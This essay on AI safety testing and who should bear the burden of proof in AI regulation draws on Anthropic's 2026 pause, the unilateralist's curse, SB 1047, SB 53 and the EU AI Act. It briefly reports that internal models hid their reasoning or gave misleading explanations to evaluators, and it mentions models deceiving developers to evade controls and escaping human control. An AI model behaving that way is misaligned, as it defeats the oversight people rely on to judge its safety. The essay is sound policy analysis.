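Doubts about testing grew in the autumn. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies were worried about their most advanced internal models. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, one of the staff's concerns was that some internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied the people checking.

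If that is right, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and developers will find it harder to rule out danger just as their models become more capable. These claims come from sources inside the companies, and outsiders can't examine the models to check them.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During the delay, it would move technical staff to safety work and improve security around its model weights. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

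*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Anthropic had no test results for a model it had not yet trained. It placed the burden of proof on itself and decided not to train a more capable model until the company's security and its methods for controlling the model's behaviour met a higher standard.

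Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and wrote of "costly delays". Investors seemed less worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company went public. A single rise in the share price is poor evidence of what a delay will cost, but it suggests that investors do not always react badly when a company is cautious.

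### Several developers deciding separately

One company's caution protects the public only if its competitors are cautious too. Suppose that five developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

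The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. One of their examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. If each scientist judges the dangers separately, the one who most underestimates them will publish. This can happen even when everyone means well, because some honest estimates of the danger will be too low.

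To bring the combined chance of a miss back to 10 percent, each of the five developers would have to reduce its own chance of a miss to about 2 percent. With the same tests, a developer can do this only by accepting more false alarms. If safe and dangerous models scored like the inspector's items in the worked example, each developer would have to hold back 51 percent of safe models instead of 24 percent.

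Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. A developer that wants to release a model when four equally well-informed rivals have held back similar ones should ask whether it has noticed something they missed or has underestimated the danger. But companies keep many of their test results secret, so a developer may not know why its rivals are waiting, or even that they are.

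The 41 percent figure assumes independent errors. Developers who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the chance of at least one wrongful release closer to 10 percent but makes it more likely that all five release a dangerous model.

Rivalry, by contrast, weakens a developer's reason to hold back. If a developer expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous model next month, waiting prevents only a month of harm. The developer may conclude that this is not worth the loss of business. If all five developers reason this way, they may all release models that each would have held back if the others had agreed to do the same.

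Giving more people the power to stop a release reverses the problem. In the table, five assessors examine a single model. Each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it, whether it is safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one assessor can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree to release it | 0.9% | 0.9% |
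| Any one assessor can veto it | 0.001% | 41% |

If a company's safety team, its board, an outside evaluator and two government agencies could each veto a release, a dangerous model would almost never get through, but two out of every five safe models would be blocked too. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one, and on how many models are dangerous.

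A majority vote does well on both errors because it combines five separate opinions. The advantage shrinks if the assessors all rely on the developer's own tests. A vote also works only if the minority has to accept the result, and none of these companies can force a rival to accept it.

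## AI legislation: who should bear the burden of proof

A law can hold rival developers to the same limits, which no developer can impose on the others. Lawmakers have to decide how much evidence of danger they need before they restrict everyone. Some people think a little evidence is enough because nobody can undo a catastrophe, while others want a great deal because bad laws are also hard to undo.

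### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues for the first view in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, saying that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from Heather Douglas, who wrote about inductive risk in the dioxin studies. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the possibility that AI could destroy humanity should be treated the way emergency room doctors treat a possible heart attack.

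Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. The editorial called warnings of extinction fearmongering and suggested that they help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price doesn't claim that the warnings are correct, but he points out that leading AI scientists disagree about them and that the editors could not have had the expertise to settle the matter. He argues that wrongly dismissing such a danger would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so those who want to dismiss it should bear the heavier burden of proof. They need to be almost certain, after allowing for the chance that they are mistaken.

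The editors' better argument was that attention is limited. The EPA, for example, neglected radon while it worked on hazards that frightened the public more. Price replies that decisions about today's AI will constrain what people can do later, and that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway. This reply is convincing for measures that help with both, such as testing models before release, but less so for dividing a fixed research budget.

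Price also answers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He draws a comparison with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued that cold could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials, but the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 flights was close to the engineers' figure. Price says that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgements, and that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are too high to count as Pascal's mugging.

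### Taking a risk seriously and restricting it

Price's argument is mainly about which dangers deserve serious attention. A law that restricts AI needs more support, because a probability high enough to justify funding research may be too low to justify banning a widely useful technology. The *Challenger* engineers wanted to delay the launch until the weather was warmer, which is much easier to justify than grounding the shuttle permanently.

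Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. For an AI system that could kill eight billion people, a one-in-10-million risk of doing so means 800 expected deaths, so the limit is hardly strict. Even so, no developer could show that its model met it. The trial with 153 novices could not even rule out that AI doubled their chances of success in the laboratory. A law requiring developers to prove that the risk was below one in 10 million would therefore amount to a ban. The figure is much more useful for deciding which dangers to investigate.

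Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, apply the low bar to cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that the effect would lead to a useful source of energy. Messinger and colleagues argue that, with cheap, clean energy at stake, the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that the effect did not exist. They also blame *Nature* for encouraging ridicule that made the field disreputable and discouraged scientists from looking again.

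Two of the three authors work on a government-funded cold fusion project, and they acknowledge that they are not detached observers. Their distinction is sound whether or not cold fusion is real, and it matches the distinction between the show-danger and rule-out standards for AI models.

But the cold fusion case also shows why a low bar for taking claims seriously cannot settle whether to restrict AI. If dismissing a possible source of clean energy is a grave error, so is blocking an AI system that might find cures for diseases. A government that follows the principle has to take both the possible harms and the possible benefits of AI seriously, and it still needs a way to decide whether to restrict it. Taking cold fusion seriously was also cheap and did not require closing any power stations. The 1989 panel favoured modest support for careful experiments, and in 2023 the Department of Energy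 announced $10 million for research.

### Errors that markets correct

The usual argument for a high bar comes from antitrust law, which deals with monopolies and unfair competition. In a 1984 article, the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook said judges often can't tell whether a business practice harms or helps competition. Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook* quotes his view that the law should minimise the total cost of harmful practices that escape condemnation, good practices that courts condemn or deter, and the legal system itself. He concluded that "errors on the side of excusing questionable practices are preferable."

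His main reason was that markets tend to correct a miss. If a court wrongly lets a company keep a monopoly, its high prices will attract competitors, who will eventually bring prices down. If the court wrongly condemns a useful practice, every other company has to avoid it too, and the precedent may stand for decades.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group known as ICLE, makes much the same case about AI. In comments to the White House science office, it proposed that regulators rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they gather evidence. It argued that waiting has "option value" because regulators can write better rules once they know more. If customers had disliked Amazon's Prime subscription, they would have stopped paying for it, but no market removes a bad regulation. (When ICLE cites Easterbrook by name in an earlier filing,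 it is for his remark that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did.)

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, explain why bad laws last. Once a statute passes, companies reorganise around it, and the people who earn a living from compliance have a reason to defend it. One state's mistake can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture in effect became national, and manufacturers across the country filled sofas with flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, which already have rules for negligence, defective products and defamation. Judges can adapt these rules case by case, and each lawsuit reveals something about how the technology fails.

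ICLE adds that regulation can protect large companies from competition. OpenAI could easily pay $1 million a year to comply with a new rule, but a small rival might not survive that expense. So a large developer's support for regulation is weak evidence that the public needs it.

### Whether anyone could correct a catastrophe

Even in antitrust, critics dispute Easterbrook's assumptions. *Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis* argues that opponents of enforcement systematically overstate how common and serious false alarms are, and understate misses. With AI, who should bear the burden of proof depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot defames someone, the victim can sue and the developer can fix the fault. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, no company could compensate all the victims, and no later rule could undo the deaths. If people permanently lost control of AI, there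 might be no court or market left to correct the mistake.

In a passage quoted in chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane says that looms, cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power all had dangerous side effects, but that there has "always been time to learn" and to regulate once people understood the problem. That is a fair description of those technologies, but their worst accidents left most of society intact, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might do more damage. His argument also has a version of the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, because if a technology had ever killed everyone before they had time to learn, nobody would be alive to observe it.

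ICLE's preferred precedent is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. It stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting most rules to protect paying passengers' safety unless a serious accident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and obtain their consent. The industry then developed reusable rockets and private lunar landers, and regulators gained years of flight data.

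However, the FAA kept its power to protect people on the ground. Congress relaxed the rules only for passengers who had chosen to fly, which is close to Shrader-Frechette's view that companies need the consent of people they put at risk. Nobody outside an AI company consents to the danger of an engineered pandemic, so on this precedent the public should keep its protection while regulators learn. A delay in regulating can also be hard to end. The ban on passenger safety rules was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

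We can compare the two kinds of stickiness with an invented example. Suppose a type of model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and finding out will take a year. If it is dangerous, there is a 2 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster during that year. A new law would prevent the disaster and cost $1 billion a year. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.1 × 0.02 × $2 trillion, or $4 billion. If the model turns out to be safe, an ordinary statute stays in force for ten years, while a statute with an expiry date lapses after one.

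| Choice now | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait a year | $4 billion |
| Pass an ordinary statute | $9.1 billion |
| Pass a statute that expires after a year | $1 billion |

The lawmaker should reject the ordinary statute and pass the temporary one. If the possible loss were ten times as large, waiting would cost $40 billion, and even the ordinary statute would be worth passing. So the difficulty of repealing laws is a good reason to include expiry dates, but it doesn't justify waiting when the possible loss is large enough.

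Dickinson and Frazier accept part of this. They would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that threaten society as a whole. They also recommend "sunset" clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators find evidence that it works. The law's supporters would then bear the burden of proof at renewal. But Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will write laws this way, because politicians gain more from visible action than from careful review.

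### When nobody trusts the probability

The example assumed a 10 percent chance of danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters are putting numbers on their intuitions. Nobody can check how good those forecasters are, because a record of predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events.

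In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 percent. If missing the danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for restricting AI is a chance of about 1 percent. A government using that threshold would restrict AI if it believed the experts but not if it believed the superforecasters.

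Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price would answer that leaving AI alone also relies on such a belief, namely that the danger is small. Both have a point, because a state owes people reasons they can examine, whether it restricts them or fails to protect them.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) recommends making society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. For instance, governments can strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, which would help even if AI never became dangerous. Resilience makes a miss less harmful. If it reduced the cost ratio in the tournament example from 100 to 20, the threshold would rise to 4.8 percent, and a government that believed either group would leave AI unrestricted.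 The approach works best for dangers that society can survive. Better software security would help little if a far more capable AI escaped human control.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, would likewise spread defensive AI as widely as possible. He suggests focusing any access restrictions on the most dangerous abilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on customers. This resembles OpenAI's plan to give vetted users fewer restrictions, and it spares most people from being restricted over a false alarm. But it works only while the developer controls access, because someone who steals a model's weights can skip the identity check.

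The economist Kim Kaivanto, who with a co-author treated the precautionary principle as an approximation, looks for a middle position in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). The paper compares the expected cost of wrongly stopping an innovation with that of wrongly allowing it. Regulators should stop the innovation if wrongly stopping it has a much smaller expected cost, and allow it if that cost is much larger. In between, they should "wait and monitor", for example through a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product on a limited scale under supervision.

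Kaivanto thinks this would not work well for general-purpose AI models, because they have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the harm from either error. He also notes that when the public stops trusting scientific evidence, the wait-and-monitor range disappears, because monitoring can no longer change anyone's mind. Each interest group then demands either a ban or no restrictions, according to its own view of the harms.

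### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but those that wait may leave people unprotected.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding more evidence can become a way to avoid regulation altogether. Tobacco companies used this tactic for decades. AI companies also control much of the evidence, since they decide which tests to run and which results to publish. The paper therefore distinguishes rules that limit what developers may do from rules that make them document, assess and report it. Reporting rules need less justification because they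 cost less and help regulators decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The paper lists fifteen such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) propose in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments encourage testing before AI models are released, monitor harm afterwards, require more openness about safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. By giving regulators more evidence, these measures may reduce both false alarms and missed catastrophes.

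Dickinson and Frazier are right that reports are useless if nobody competent reads them. They propose "sunrise" clauses, under which a rule takes effect only when the agency responsible has the staff and methods to enforce it. But a legislature hostile to the rule could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the staff. Another proposal is to delay some rules until AI can do most of the compliance work. That would make unnecessary rules less expensive to comply with, but a model might become dangerous before AI could do that work.

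A rule can also take effect when a test gives a particular result. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes that developers promise to add specific safeguards if a model acquires a certain ability, and to delay its release if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about how soon an ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who thinks models will never help novices build biological weapons should also expect the promise to burden developers very little.

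Under a conditional commitment, safeguards take effect only if a test finds the dangerous ability, so someone still has to decide whether an unclear result counts as a pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes treated unclear results as failures. But unlike a statute, a promise is something a company can rewrite on its own when keeping it becomes expensive.

### What the laws require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put much of the burden on developers. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In court, the state would still have had to prove that the developer had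 broken the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he did not ask for proof of harm before regulating. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His main objection was that the bill covered only models that were very expensive to train, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people were using a model in a risky setting.

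Dickinson and Frazier criticise the same threshold for the opposite reason. They say that as computing gets cheaper, a limit meant for a few extreme models will cover many ordinary ones. The two criticisms are compatible because computing power is a rough indicator of danger, so a rule based on it will miss some dangerous small models and raise false alarms about safe large ones.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state, and several of them later wrote the paper with Bommasani. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

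| Law | Who must act | What they must show or do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Have a safety plan and a means of shutdown; take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Before training, then before release |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments | By the time of release |
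| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, and assess and reduce the risks | Before release and afterwards |

The European Union most explicitly places the burden of proof on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but if its arguments fail, it must meet the Act's duties for such models. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by ordering a provider to withdraw a model.

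The two laws also differ on which incidents developers must report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI products and never adapted to the models behind them. An incident counts if it leads to an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss may therefore go unreported, even though it could be the best warning regulators get. SB 53 covers at least one kind of near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

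AI laws have been easier to change than Dickinson and Frazier feared. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, another law for developers of advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. It is too early to say whether any of these laws has prevented a catastrophe or blocked a useful model. Because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, a false alarm under it does far less harm than one under SB 1047 would have. However, SB 53 also does less to stop a developer that discloses a danger and releases the model anyway.

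### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published in September 2026, before Anthropic's own pause. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. In effect, he argued that developing dangerous AI too quickly is worse than delaying safe AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

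President Donald Trump took the opposite view. Axios reported that month, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, that he had rejected other restraints, and he later vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration has long presented AI as a race that the United States must win against China. On that view, a false alarm does much more harm than a few months of lost sales, because a rival could use those months to take the lead.

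On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Stout's warning about independent verifiers applies to such auditors, and to Amodei's evaluators if the companies pay them. Credit-rating agencies also depended on the firms they assessed, so they had a reason to keep those firms happy.

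The race argument is strongest against a country slowing down alone. Doing so may avert as little harm as one developer waiting while its rivals continue. An agreement that slowed both countries would avert more harm and leave neither behind, provided each could check that the other was complying. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators on its own, but it can't negotiate an agreement between countries.
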